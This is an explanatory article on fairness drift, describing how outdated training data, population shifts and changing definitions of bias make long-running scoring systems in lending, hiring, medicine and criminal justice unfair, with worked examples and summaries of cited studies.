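# How outdated training data and changing public definitions of bias make long-running AI systems unfair

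## How a fair AI system can become biased without being changed

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use AI systems to score and sort people. Before such a system goes into service, its builders can compare how it treats different groups, and they may call it fair if the differences are small. That judgment applies only to the system, the population and the definition of fairness at the time of the test. The system can then run unchanged for years while the population it scores changes or the public revises its view of what fairness requires. Researchers use the term *fairness drift* for a change in how evenly a system treats groups after it enters service.

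The drift can make a system more or less fair. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) describes a case from Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor estimates each home's value, taxes the owner on that estimate and keeps it for three years. In the county's southern suburbs, the 2017 estimates were too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Liu measures this with a slope that is zero when cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio of assessed value to sale price. It started at -0.46. House prices then rose much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods than in the most expensive ones, and the slope moved to -0.38 before the assessor had revised any estimates. This change happened to benefit poorer owners, but if prices had risen faster in the expensive neighbourhoods, the same estimates would have become less fair to them.

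### Learning from past records

A model learns from cases whose outcomes people already know. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that each training example pairs a description of a case (say, a borrower's income and credit history) with an outcome (repaid or did not). A learning algorithm fits a scoring rule $r(x)$ so that its outputs are as close as possible to those outcomes, for instance by minimizing the sum of squared differences. Someone then picks a threshold $t$, and the resulting system is a set of fixed numbers that answers "yes" whenever $r(x) > t$.

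Simple scoring formulas behave the same way once in use, even if nobody fitted them to data. The textbook's example is the body mass index, weight divided by height squared, which dates back to Adolphe Quetelet in the nineteenth century. A clinic that flagged everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes would be using it as a classifier, and would wrongly flag tall people more often because the index is too high for them. Here, *deployed model* means any trained model or scoring formula in regular use on real people or content.

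The mathematics behind this treats a population as a fixed probability distribution, but real populations change, sometimes fast. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) therefore separates the development population, on which builders train and test a model, from the use population, on which the model is later used and which may differ from the first.

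Some systems keep learning after release, but a test result applies only to the version tested, so every change to the model's parameters calls for a new test. Freezing the model ensures that the tested version is the one in use. This is less certain for language models that a provider hosts and customers use over the internet. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes cases where the provider changes how it delivers the same model from cases where it replaces the model but keeps the name. A customer who has changed nothing may therefore be using something different from what the auditors examined.

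Replacing a model can take years. American lenders that sell mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans, supply the borrower's credit score. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), a policy page of the US housing finance regulator, for decades that score had to come from a single model, Classic FICO. Congress ordered a process for approving newer models in 2018, and the regulator approved two in 2022. The companies accepted their first loans scored with one of these models in April 2026 and opened it to all approved lenders that September. They still accept Classic FICO, which has no retirement date. A model can therefore stay in use for many years after its regulator starts looking for a better one, though this doesn't prove that the old score became less fair.

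### What a fairness test measures

Most fairness tests start by counting four kinds of prediction. In a screen that picks out suitable job applicants, true positives (TP) are suitable people it accepts, false negatives (FN) are suitable people it rejects, false positives (FP) are unsuitable people it accepts, and true negatives (TN) are unsuitable people it rejects. The tester then calculates a measure from these counts for each *protected group*, a group that law or policy protects from unfair treatment, such as one defined by race, sex or age. The difference between two groups on that measure is the *fairness gap*.

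| Measure | Formula within a group | What it means for groups to be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | $\frac{TP+FP}{TP+FP+TN+FN}$ | The same share of each group gets a "yes" (statistical parity) |
| Sensitivity | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | Suitable people have the same chance of a "yes" (equal opportunity) |
| Specificity | $\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$ | Unsuitable people have the same chance of a "no" (with equal sensitivity: equalised odds, or error rate balance) |
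| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | A "yes" is right equally often (predictive parity) |
| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s)=s$ | Of people with a score of 20%, about 20% have the outcome in every group |

In the last row, $S$ is the score and $Y=1$ means that the outcome occurs. Some writers use a weaker definition of calibration, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same risk in each group, whether or not that risk equals the score's value.

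*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) examines which fairness measures researchers used in 21 studies published between January 2023 and March 2024. Equal opportunity appeared 11 times, statistical parity 10 times and calibration twice. Every measure found in the review assesses fairness at a single point in time.

A model usually cannot satisfy the whole table. The obstacle is the *base rate*, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome really occurs. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the algebra, which takes only a few lines. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, there are $\text{sensitivity} \times p \times N$ true positives and $(1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p) \times N$ false positives. Precision fixes the ratio of false to true positives at $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$. Putting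 these together gives

$$1-\text{specificity} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{sensitivity}.$$

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different base rates, the false positive rate on the left-hand side of the equation must differ between them. Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. Suppose the score had a precision of 65% and a sensitivity of 60% in both groups. By the equation, it would wrongly label as high risk about 34% of the Black defendants who do not reoffend and about 21% of the white defendants who do not. A better model would lower both figures, but if precision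 and sensitivity stayed equal across the groups, the gap would close only if everyone the model labeled high risk went on to reoffend. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found a similar conflict for scores without a threshold, between calibration and the requirement that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score in each group.

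People usually cite this result to explain why a designer must choose among measures, but it also matters for systems that stay in service for years, because base rates change. Two groups with equal base rates can match on every measure in the table. If their base rates later diverge, an imperfect model can no longer have the same precision, sensitivity and specificity for both groups, so one that passed every test at launch must start failing at least one of them.

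### The applicants change, or the test changes

A hypothetical firm screens job applicants with a model trained on its own staff records. In the launch year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group would do the job well. For each sex, the model accepts 400 of the 500 suitable applicants and 100 of the 500 unsuitable ones. Sensitivity, specificity and precision are therefore 80% for both men and women, and the selection rate is 50% for both.

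Ten years later many suitable women have learned the trade through online courses that hardly existed when the firm compiled its records. The model gives most of its weight to university degrees, so it scores these women low, and it now accepts only 300 of the 500 suitable women while still accepting 400 of the 500 suitable men. Sensitivity for women has fallen to 60%. The firm runs the same test as before and finds a gap of 20 percentage points. The cause is *outdated training data*: data that once described the people a system serves and no longer does. (Populations can move away from old data in several ways, which the next section separates.)

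The firm would not notice if it checked only the ratio of selection rates. The rate is now 40% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of exactly four-fifths. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) described US enforcement guidelines as generally treating a ratio *below* four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

The same model can come to be counted as biased even if the applicants stay as they were in the launch year. At launch, the firm compared men with women but didn't look at age. When Parliament later made age a protected characteristic, the firm sorted the same decisions by age. Of the 1,000 suitable applicants, the model had accepted 100 of the 200 who were over fifty (50%) and 700 of the 800 younger ones (87.5%). That gap had existed since the first day, but nobody with authority over the firm had counted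 it as bias. This is a *definition change*, meaning that what the public, the law or a profession counts as bias changes while the model stays the same.

A new definition of bias can also change the measure while keeping the same groups. The dispute over COMPAS shows that the choice of measure can determine whether a score counts as biased, although in that case opposing sides held the two definitions at the same time. ProPublica compared error rates and found the score biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made the score, compared precision and found no bias. Chouldechova's analysis confirms both sets of figures. If a court system switched from Northpointe's definition to ProPublica's, a score that had passed would fail, even though the defendants and figures were unchanged.

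The two routes to bias need different fixes. Newer records can help the firm with the women who studied online, because those records will include some of them doing the job well. Newer records of the same kind will do little for applicants over fifty, because the pattern in the records has not changed, so the firm has to change what it requires the model to do.

Both routes differ from starting with unjust data. If the firm's managers had always rated women's work below its worth, the model would have been unfair from the first day, and a test that treated their ratings as the truth could easily miss it. Suresh and Guttag describe a similar case, in which a developer notices that his model rates few women as suitable candidates. He collects many more records of women, but nothing improves because the problem is in the human ratings he trained the model on. Even when records are accurate,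 people may not want a model to follow them. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that proportion is a question about values that careful sampling cannot answer. Opinion on such questions can shift, so the boundary between unjust data and a changed definition of bias is not perfectly sharp.

### Two names with several meanings

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Historical bias in AI systems* (2020) uses "historical bias" to mean that training data no longer reflect current reality, though other writers use the term in an incompatible sense. In its fictional example, a company uses an AI system to choose customers partly by income. Australia's gender pay gap, measured on total pay, narrowed from 24.7% in 2014 to 20.8% in 2019, so older data make women look like worse customers than they now are. The system wrongly rejects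 3 women in 20 when trained on 2015 data and 2 in 20 when trained on 2017 data. When trained on 2019 data, it wrongly rejects one man and one woman because there are too few records to learn from, so discarding older data can also cause errors.

Most other sources use *historical bias* to mean past injustice, even when it was recorded accurately. Suresh and Guttag say that historical bias exists even when data are perfectly measured and sampled. They classify ageing data as "representation bias", because records that represented Boston thirty years ago probably do not represent it today. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Mitigation* guidance also ties historical bias to existing patterns of discrimination, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists "social", "life" and "structural" bias as other names for it. From here on, *historical bias* follows the majority usage and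 means past injustice reflected in the records, while *outdated training data* means data that no longer match current conditions.

"Temporal bias" is an even looser term. Schwartz and colleagues define it as bias from differences in populations and behaviour over time. Barr and colleagues extend it to the effects of new policies and of changes in how people report events. Emory and Grossman (2026) prefer "temporal drift" in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, so lawyers may meet the same problem under that name. The Turing Institute distinguishes "chronological bias", which arises when staff collected parts of one dataset under different rules at different times, from "training-serving skew", which includes using a model on the same population much later. All these definitions concern changes in the world or in the records, and none includes changes in what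 people count as bias. "Temporal bias" would therefore leave out half of the subject, so the more specific terms are better.

### Unintended, but not nobody's responsibility

Bias from either route is usually unintended. No one at the hypothetical firm decided to turn away women who had studied online. Schwartz and colleagues note that statistical bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent.

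An organisation may be responsible for an unfair result even if nobody intended it. US law has long recognised both disparate treatment, which Emory and Grossman describe as intentional, and *disparate impact*, under which a neutral rule can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. The Australian Human Rights Commission warns that rejecting women because of outdated income data could in some circumstances be unlawful under the country's Sex Discrimination Act. Even when nobody chose the result, people selected the records and the fairness measure, and people keep the system running, with or without checking it. Schwartz and colleagues advise organisations to make a specific team, and often a specific person, accountable for managing bias, as large consumer finance companies already do with a chief model risk officer.

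## How a population moves away from the data a model learned from

The hiring model in the example went wrong because many suitable women no longer had the degrees that suitable women in its training records had. Populations can also change in other ways, and the kind of change determines which fairness measures fail. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives.

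Let $X$ stand for the features a model uses (age, income, test results), $Y$ for the outcome and $A$ for a person's group. A population is then a probability distribution over all three, which splits into parts in two ways:

$$P(X,Y,A) = P(A)\,P(Y\mid A)\,P(X\mid Y,A) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A)\,P(Y\mid X,A).$$

$P(A)$ is the mix of groups, and $P(Y\mid A)$ gives each group's base rate. $P(X\mid Y,A)$ describes the features of people with and without the outcome in each group, such as the symptoms of sick and healthy patients. $P(Y\mid X,A)$ is the relationship between features and outcome that a model tries to learn.

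*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) names each kind of shift after the part that changes. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) notes that several kinds often occur together in practice.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | $P(A)$, the mix of groups | Migration into a lender's region |
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same | An ageing population |
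| Label shift (prior probability shift) | $P(Y)$, the base rate | A vaccine that makes a disease rarer |
| Concept shift (concept drift) | $P(Y\mid X)$, the link between features and outcome | A legal reform |
| Correlation shift | How strongly $Y$ and $A$ go together | One group's incomes catching up with another's |

### The mix of people, and the link between features and outcome

Suppose migration raises one group's share of a lender's applicants from 5% to 20%, while the people within each group stay much the same. All the fairness measures in the earlier table are calculated within a group, so none of them changes. Only totals such as overall accuracy change, because the growing group counts for more. In practice, newcomers often differ from the earlier members of the category the lender puts them in, and then the measures for that category can change too. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness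 through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability under such changes, so that a classifier's guarantees would hold for any mix of groups.

The link between features and outcome can change even if the same people stay, as it did in Cook County when the same houses began to sell for more. Liu concludes that between updates, the market rather than the model determines which way over- and undervaluation drift. A policy reform can change the link suddenly. If a state stops prosecuting cannabis possession, a person with a given record becomes less likely to be rearrested, and a score trained on older arrests will overstate the risk. The error will be largest for whichever group the police used to arrest most often for possession. The link can also differ between generations. Researchers have measured this *cohort bias* in crime risk scores.

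### What survives a change in base rates

Base rates often change by different amounts in different groups. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) work out how this affects a fixed model, assuming that $P(Y\mid A)$ may change in each group but $P(X\mid Y,A)$ stays the same. For example, a disease may become more or less common in a group, while the group's sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. They call this kind of change *group-conditional prior probability shift*.

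Take a hypothetical screening model that flags patients for an invasive follow-up test. It has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 (a specificity of 0.9) in two groups, and 20% of each group has the disease. A vaccination campaign then reaches only one of the groups and halves its base rate to 10%. For every 1,000 people in that group:

| | Before (base rate 20%) | After (base rate 10%) |
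|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% |

Sensitivity stays put because it depends only on what sick people look like, and there are now fewer of them but they look the same. The same goes for the false positive rate among healthy people. Selection rate and precision, however, mix sick and healthy people together, and the base rate $p$ sets the proportions:

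$$\text{selection rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}}.$$

A model that passed every test at launch now satisfies equalised odds but fails statistical parity and predictive parity. The ratio of the two selection rates is 17 to 24, or 0.71, which would be below the four-fifths threshold in a hiring screen.

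It is less clear whether anyone has been wronged. A healthy person in the vaccinated group is no more likely to be flagged than before, and the number of false alarms has risen only from 80 to 90. But most people flagged in that group are now healthy, so a doctor who gives a flag the same weight in both groups will send them for an invasive test they don't need.

Calibration also fails. When a group's base rate changes in this way, the change multiplies the odds of disease at every score by the same factor, the new base-rate odds divided by the old. That factor is (1/9)/(1/4), or 4/9, for the vaccinated group, so only about 31% of vaccinated patients with a score of 50% now have the disease.

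Could both groups' base rates change and leave the selection rates equal? Asiaee and Aryan prove that, for a model that does better than chance in both groups, this happens only if

$$\frac{\text{change in base rate, group 1}}{\text{change in base rate, group 2}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}_2 - \text{false positive rate}_2}{\text{sensitivity}_1 - \text{false positive rate}_1}.$$

Because the screening model has the same error rates in both groups, the gap between the groups' flag rates stays the same only if both base rates move by the same number of percentage points. If the difference between sensitivity and false positive rate were half as large in one group, that group's base rate would have to move twice as far. For precision to stay equal, the odds of disease must change by the same factor in both groups. Populations could meet either condition by chance, but there is no general reason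 to expect it.

Asiaee and Aryan checked the formulas on artificial data. As they varied the base rates, the equalised-odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the selection-rate gap ranged from near zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled UCI Adult, a set of 1994 US census records, to give men and women new base rates of high income. With base rates of 8% and 45%, an unadjusted model had a selection-rate gap of 21.6 percentage points. With base rates of 20% and 25%, the gap was still 14.9 points, although the base rates were only 5 points apart. By the selection-rate formula, a gap that much larger than the difference in base rates must come mostly from differences in the model's error rates, which this kind of shift does not change.

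The researchers could restore equal selection rates by setting a new threshold for each group, but this made other fairness measures worse. On artificial data in which the two groups swapped base rates of 30% and 50%, the new thresholds cut the selection-rate gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, the precision gap rose from 0.144 to 0.229, and accuracy fell by about two points. Because the researchers built the data to satisfy their assumption, the results confirm the algebra but can't show how often real populations change in this way.

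### The reason for the change matters

Sensitivity and specificity can change when base rates change. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from age alone and flags everyone in the older of two age bands. The disease affects 5% of younger people and 40% of older people. A group of 1,000 people starts with 800 younger and 200 older members and ages until there are 500 of each. The model's sensitivity rises from 67% to 89%, and its specificity falls from 86% to 61%.

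At first the group has 120 cases. The model flags 200 people, including 80 of the cases, so its sensitivity is 67%. Its false positive rate, the share of healthy people it flags, is 14%. After the group has aged, it has 225 cases, and the model flags 500 people, including 200 of the cases. Sensitivity has risen to 89% and the false positive rate to 39%. Precision is 40% both times, and the risk scores are as accurate as before, because the risk at each age has not changed.

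This is almost the reverse of the vaccination example, although a group's base rate changed in both. Vaccination left error rates unchanged because sick and healthy people each looked the same as before, whereas here the risk at each age stayed the same, which protected calibration. An organisation therefore needs some idea of why the base rate changed before it relies on equalised odds to last. Asiaee and Aryan's assumption may fit diseases with stable symptoms fairly well, but it fits less well when the change also alters the mix of cases, as when a vaccine prevents mild illness more often than severe illness. In the hiring example, the assumption failed even though base rates did not change, because suitable women came to have different qualifications.

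### When a fairness correction goes out of date

Roh and colleagues describe changing base rates with a single number, the correlation between outcome and group. For two groups (coded 1 and 0) it is

$$\rho = \frac{P(Y{=}1,A{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0,A{=}0) - P(Y{=}1,A{=}0)\,P(Y{=}0,A{=}1)}{\sqrt{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)\,P(A{=}1)\,P(A{=}0)}}.$$

If the overall share of positive outcomes and the group sizes stay the same, $\rho$ is proportional to the difference between the two base rates. In the vaccination example, with groups of equal size, $\rho$ rises from 0 to about 0.14. A *correlation shift* is any change in $\rho$ between training and use.

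The correlation between group and outcome matters most for models already corrected for fairness. Many correction methods adjust training so that the model treats groups more alike, and they base the size of the adjustment on the gap in the training data. Roh and colleagues used artificial data to train a model with one such method, which keeps changing the share of training examples it draws from each group. They then tested the model on data where group and outcome were less closely correlated. Its unfairness, where zero is perfectly even, was 0.048 when the correlation was half as strong as in training and 0.108 when it was a tenth as strong. The researchers suspect that the method was correcting for a bias that the new data no longer had. When they resampled the training data to match the new correlation, unfairness fell to 0.003 in both cases. Progress towards equality can therefore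 make a corrected model less fair, though at half strength the outdated correction was still much better than none (0.173).

In one experiment, researchers trained models on census records from the 1990s and tested them on records from the 2010s. In the newer data, the share of high earners was 14.7 percentage points higher among men than among women. A sample of 1,000 new records was enough to estimate this gap at 14.0 points. Models retrained with that estimate did better than models corrected only for the old gap.

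### Why overall accuracy is a poor warning

Any of these changes can happen without lowering overall accuracy. In the vaccination example, accuracy in the affected group rises from 88% to 89% while precision drops by 20 points. Accuracy rises because the model is better at recognising healthy people than sick ones, and a larger share of the group is now healthy.

A model can also become much less accurate for a small group while its overall accuracy barely changes. Suppose a model scores 9,500 people from a majority group and 500 from a minority group, and classifies 90% of each group correctly. Some years later, it classifies 91% of the majority correctly but only 70% of the minority. The error rate in the minority group has tripled, but the total number of correct decisions has fallen only from 9,000 to 8,995, so overall accuracy still rounds to 90.0%. Even if accuracy for the majority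 had stayed at 90%, overall accuracy would have fallen by just one percentage point.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical case from lending. A credit model passes a fairness audit at launch, but six months later the lender is serving a different regional mix of applicants. The accuracy shown on the company's dashboard holds steady while the selection-rate gap grows past the level that would have blocked the launch. The lender gets no warning because nobody is measuring the gap.

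### What happened to fairness gaps in census data

For years, fairness researchers tested their methods on an outdated dataset. UCI Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used it. In 1994, 76% of the population earned less than $50,000, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model could therefore do well on Black people and women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard model was right 85% of the time overall, 91.4% of the time for Black people and 92.7% of the time for women, whereas researchers usually find that models are less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

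The 50,000-dollar income threshold was also out of date. In the 2018 data that Ding and colleagues offered as a replacement, about 37% of people earned more than that, compared with roughly 24% in 1994. The new datasets come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. They cover five tasks (predicting income, employment, public health insurance, change of address and commuting time) for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018.

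To test how a model performs as it ages, the researchers used these data to train an income model on national data from 2014 and applied it to each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the difference in selection rates between white and Black people stayed almost constant. Models corrected for equal selection rates in 2014 still met that test in 2018. Results were similar for equal opportunity and for the other four tasks. Results were far less predictable when the researchers moved a model from one state to another, and a model that met the fairness test in its home state could fail it elsewhere.

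This is the best evidence against assuming that fairness always decays with time, and it fits the algebra, since gaps can hold steady when the groups' base rates move roughly together. But it covers only four years, none with a recession, and some scores stay in use for decades. A constant gap can also be large. On the 2018 data, an uncorrected national model selected white people 17.7 percentage points more often than Black people.

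Ding and colleagues also compared a model trained and tested on 1994 data with one trained and tested on 2018 data, which came from a dataset more than thirty times larger. Sensitivity rose from 58.0% to 66.5% for white people and from 46.5% to 51.7% for Black people, so the gap widened from 11.5 to 14.8 points. Newer data removes errors caused by outdated data, but it still reflects any remaining inequality.

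### Newer results

A longer test on the same survey gave less clear results. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) trained models on 2013 data to predict whether a person was employed, then evaluated them on ten yearly surveys from 2014 to 2024, excluding 2020 because the Census Bureau published no standard one-year figures for it. They compared frozen models with models updated at fixed intervals and averaged the results over 29 states. Updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represents.

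Both calculations used the same predictions, so whether updating appeared to help depended only on the weights. In both, the updated models had a higher false positive rate for Black people than the frozen models, by 0.56 and 1.06 percentage points, even though the gap narrowed in one of them. These differences are small and come from a capped set of records, and Ceross and Zhu do not present them as national estimates.

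Economic shocks may matter more than the ordinary passage of time. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the racial gap in selection rates varied between about 0.01 and 0.03 across test years, and the gap in equal opportunity varied between 0.01 and 0.08. The swings were largest in 2020 and 2021, when a simulated recession gave employment data more influence on the predictions. Because the recession was simulated, the result is better evidence of how a downturn could disrupt a credit model than of what happened to real borrowers.

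Studies that measure only accuracy cover much longer periods. Holzinger and Colletti used 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013 to train and test models that tell male from female students. One of the most accurate models, an image network that picks out small local details, was right about 93% of the time on portraits from the last period it had trained on and 79% of the time on later ones. A much simpler network lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%. The researchers think the best models rely on details such as hairstyle and clothing, which separate the sexes sharply in one period and then go out of fashion. The better model was still ahead on average, but its lead disappeared in the most distant years. A high score at launch is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay accurate. The study did not compare errors between groups, so it cannot show which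 groups the decline affected most.

A fall in accuracy also need not mean that a model is outdated. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, looked at portraits from the same collection and found that male and female students became harder to tell apart over the decades, so even a newly trained model would struggle more with recent pictures. They propose dividing the old model's accuracy on new data by the accuracy of a model trained on that new data:

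$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{\text{accuracy at time } \tau \text{ of the model trained at time } t}{\text{accuracy at time } \tau \text{ of a model trained at time } \tau}.$$

A value near 1 means that retraining would gain little, and a low value means that the old model has fallen behind. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is outdated. Neither of Ding and colleagues' income models was out of date when tested, but the one trained on 2018 data was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the one trained on 1994 data. This is probably partly because high incomes had become more common, so guessing "low" for everyone worked less well. The same ratio could be calculated for each group, using sensitivity instead of accuracy, to see whether a group's losses come from an old model or a harder task.

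## Crime risk scores trained on an earlier generation

Courts, probation offices and social services in the United States use *risk assessment instruments* to estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime or miss a court date. Some are short points-based checklists and others are machine-learning models, but all rely on the assumption that traits linked to arrest in old records are still linked to it to the same degree. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on two generations from the same city and found large errors. The paper calls this *cohort bias*, meaning systematic error that arises when a model trained on people born in one period scores people born in another.

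### Two generations of Chicago children

The data come from a long-running project that recruited a representative sample of Chicago children in the mid-1990s and interviewed their families at home. Montana and colleagues studied 1,057 of these children. The older generation was born between 1979 and 1988 and the younger one in the mid-1990s, so members of the two generations were born 6 to 17 years apart. Illinois criminal records through 2020 show which of them were arrested between the ages of 17 and 24.

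The two generations grew up under very different conditions. Robert Sampson, who co-wrote the study, writes in an essay for the urban policy journal Vital City that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020. By age 20, the police had arrested people born in the mid-1990s at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) sorted the same people by their pattern of arrests over time. About 88% of the younger generation belonged to the group with almost no arrests, compared with 74% of the older one. The difference between the generations grew when the researchers adjusted for self-control, family welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant background, so better childhoods don't seem to explain it.

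Montana and colleagues trained models on the older generation to predict arrest between 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger one. They used two sets of features. The smaller set held six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. The larger set had 35 features, including psychological measures and neighbourhood conditions. With each set they tried four kinds of model: ordinary logistic regression, two variants (lasso and ridge) that shrink the weights to avoid fitting noise, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. All of them overpredicted arrest in the younger generation. The paper reports two in detail:

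| | Logistic regression, 6 factors | Lasso regression, 35 features |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope, older generation | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger generation | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, younger generation | 89% | 56% |
| AUC, older generation | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger generation | 0.669 | 0.712 |

The calibration slope comes from fitting a straight line through zero to the predictions and the outcomes:

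$$\text{actual arrest rate} \approx b \times \text{predicted probability}.$$

A slope $b$ of 1 means that the predictions are right on average. With a slope of 0.53, the police arrested only about 21% of the people the model rated at 40% risk. Overprediction is the predicted rate minus the actual rate, divided by the actual rate, which equals $1/b - 1$. This is $1/0.53 - 1 = 0.89$ for one model and $1/0.64 - 1 = 0.56$ for the other.

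The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a person who was later arrested has a higher score than one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The larger model's AUC fell only from 0.730 to 0.712. An agency that tracked only the AUC would have seen almost nothing wrong, even though the model's predictions were 56% too high, because the AUC depends on the order of the scores and not on their size.

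Real tools usually rely on a person's criminal record, which these models lacked. Montana and colleagues therefore added arrests at 17 or 18 as a feature and predicted arrest from 19 to 24. The slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74, but the models still overpredicted arrest by about 67% and 35%. The error persisted among people with very low self-control and among those with the highest predicted risk, so it did not come only from low-risk people getting into even less trouble. Leaving out drug arrests, where the police have a lot of discretion, barely changed the results.

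### Why lowering every score is not enough

If arrests have fallen, the obvious fix is to lower all the scores. Whether that works depends on which part of the model has gone out of date. A logistic regression calculates the probability of arrest $p$ from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots,$$

where the $x$ values are a person's features, the $\beta$ values next to them are weights, and the intercept $\beta_0$ is the same for everyone. If only the intercept had changed between the generations, a single correction would repair every score. It did change a lot. It was -0.77 in a model trained on the older generation and -1.70 in one trained on the younger, a difference that by itself cuts everyone's odds of arrest by about 60%. But several of the weights changed too:

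| Feature | Weight, older generation | Weight, younger generation | *P*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is a first-generation immigrant | -0.50 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| Caregiver is divorced, separated or widowed | -0.10 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| Caregiver is single | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.007 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | -0.11 | 0.074 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.841 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.881 |

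The *P*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true weights were the same. The old model gives a lower score to someone whose caregiver was a first-generation immigrant, but in the younger generation that background was associated with more arrests, other things being equal. Lowering every score would not correct this mistake. Montana and colleagues warn that which weights shift depends on the other features in the model, so the table is weak evidence about immigrant families in particular and better evidence that the links between risk factors and arrest are unstable.

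A single correction also can't change who ranks above whom. To check whether the ranking was out of date, the researchers scored the younger generation twice, once with a model trained on the older generation and once with a model trained on the younger. On average, only 53% of the people in the highest-risk quarter of one list were also in that quarter of the other, compared with 25% expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 44% to 64% across the eight combinations of model and feature set. A prevention programme with room for a quarter of these young people would therefore choose quite different participants depending on which generation its model was trained on.

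I would not put all of that disagreement down to social change.

 

The researchers' benchmark came from the older generation, where different methods agreed on 65% to 98% of the highest-risk quarter. But those methods all learned from the same people, while the two generations' models learned from different people, and the younger generation's weights are less precise. Even models trained on two samples from a single generation would produce somewhat different lists. The evidence that the old models exaggerate the level of risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rank people wrongly.

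### Bias or only inaccuracy

The old models overpredicted arrest in every racial group. In the younger generation, the six-factor model had a slope of 0.45 for white and other participants, 0.60 for Black participants and 0.49 for Latino participants. The 35-feature model had slopes of 0.56, 0.70 and 0.62, respectively. Montana and colleagues conclude that cohort bias is distinct from racial bias because it appears within each group.

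The model's error is a bias in the statistical sense, because it runs in one direction instead of scattering around the truth. Whether the model is also unfair, or merely inaccurate, is harder to say. The study compared the 20-year-olds of one decade with the 20-year-olds of another. If a court used such a model only on young adults, the model would exaggerate the risk of nearly all of them, and none would be worse off than their contemporaries because of their year of birth. But they would be worse off than the earlier generation, whose scores were accurate.

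The harm also depends on how the court uses the score. If it fills a fixed number of places in a supervision programme from the top of the list, exaggerating every risk by the same proportion doesn't change who is chosen. But if it treats anyone above 30% as high risk, a slope of 0.53 means that everyone with a score between 30% and about 57% is wrongly labelled high risk, because their real risk is below the threshold.

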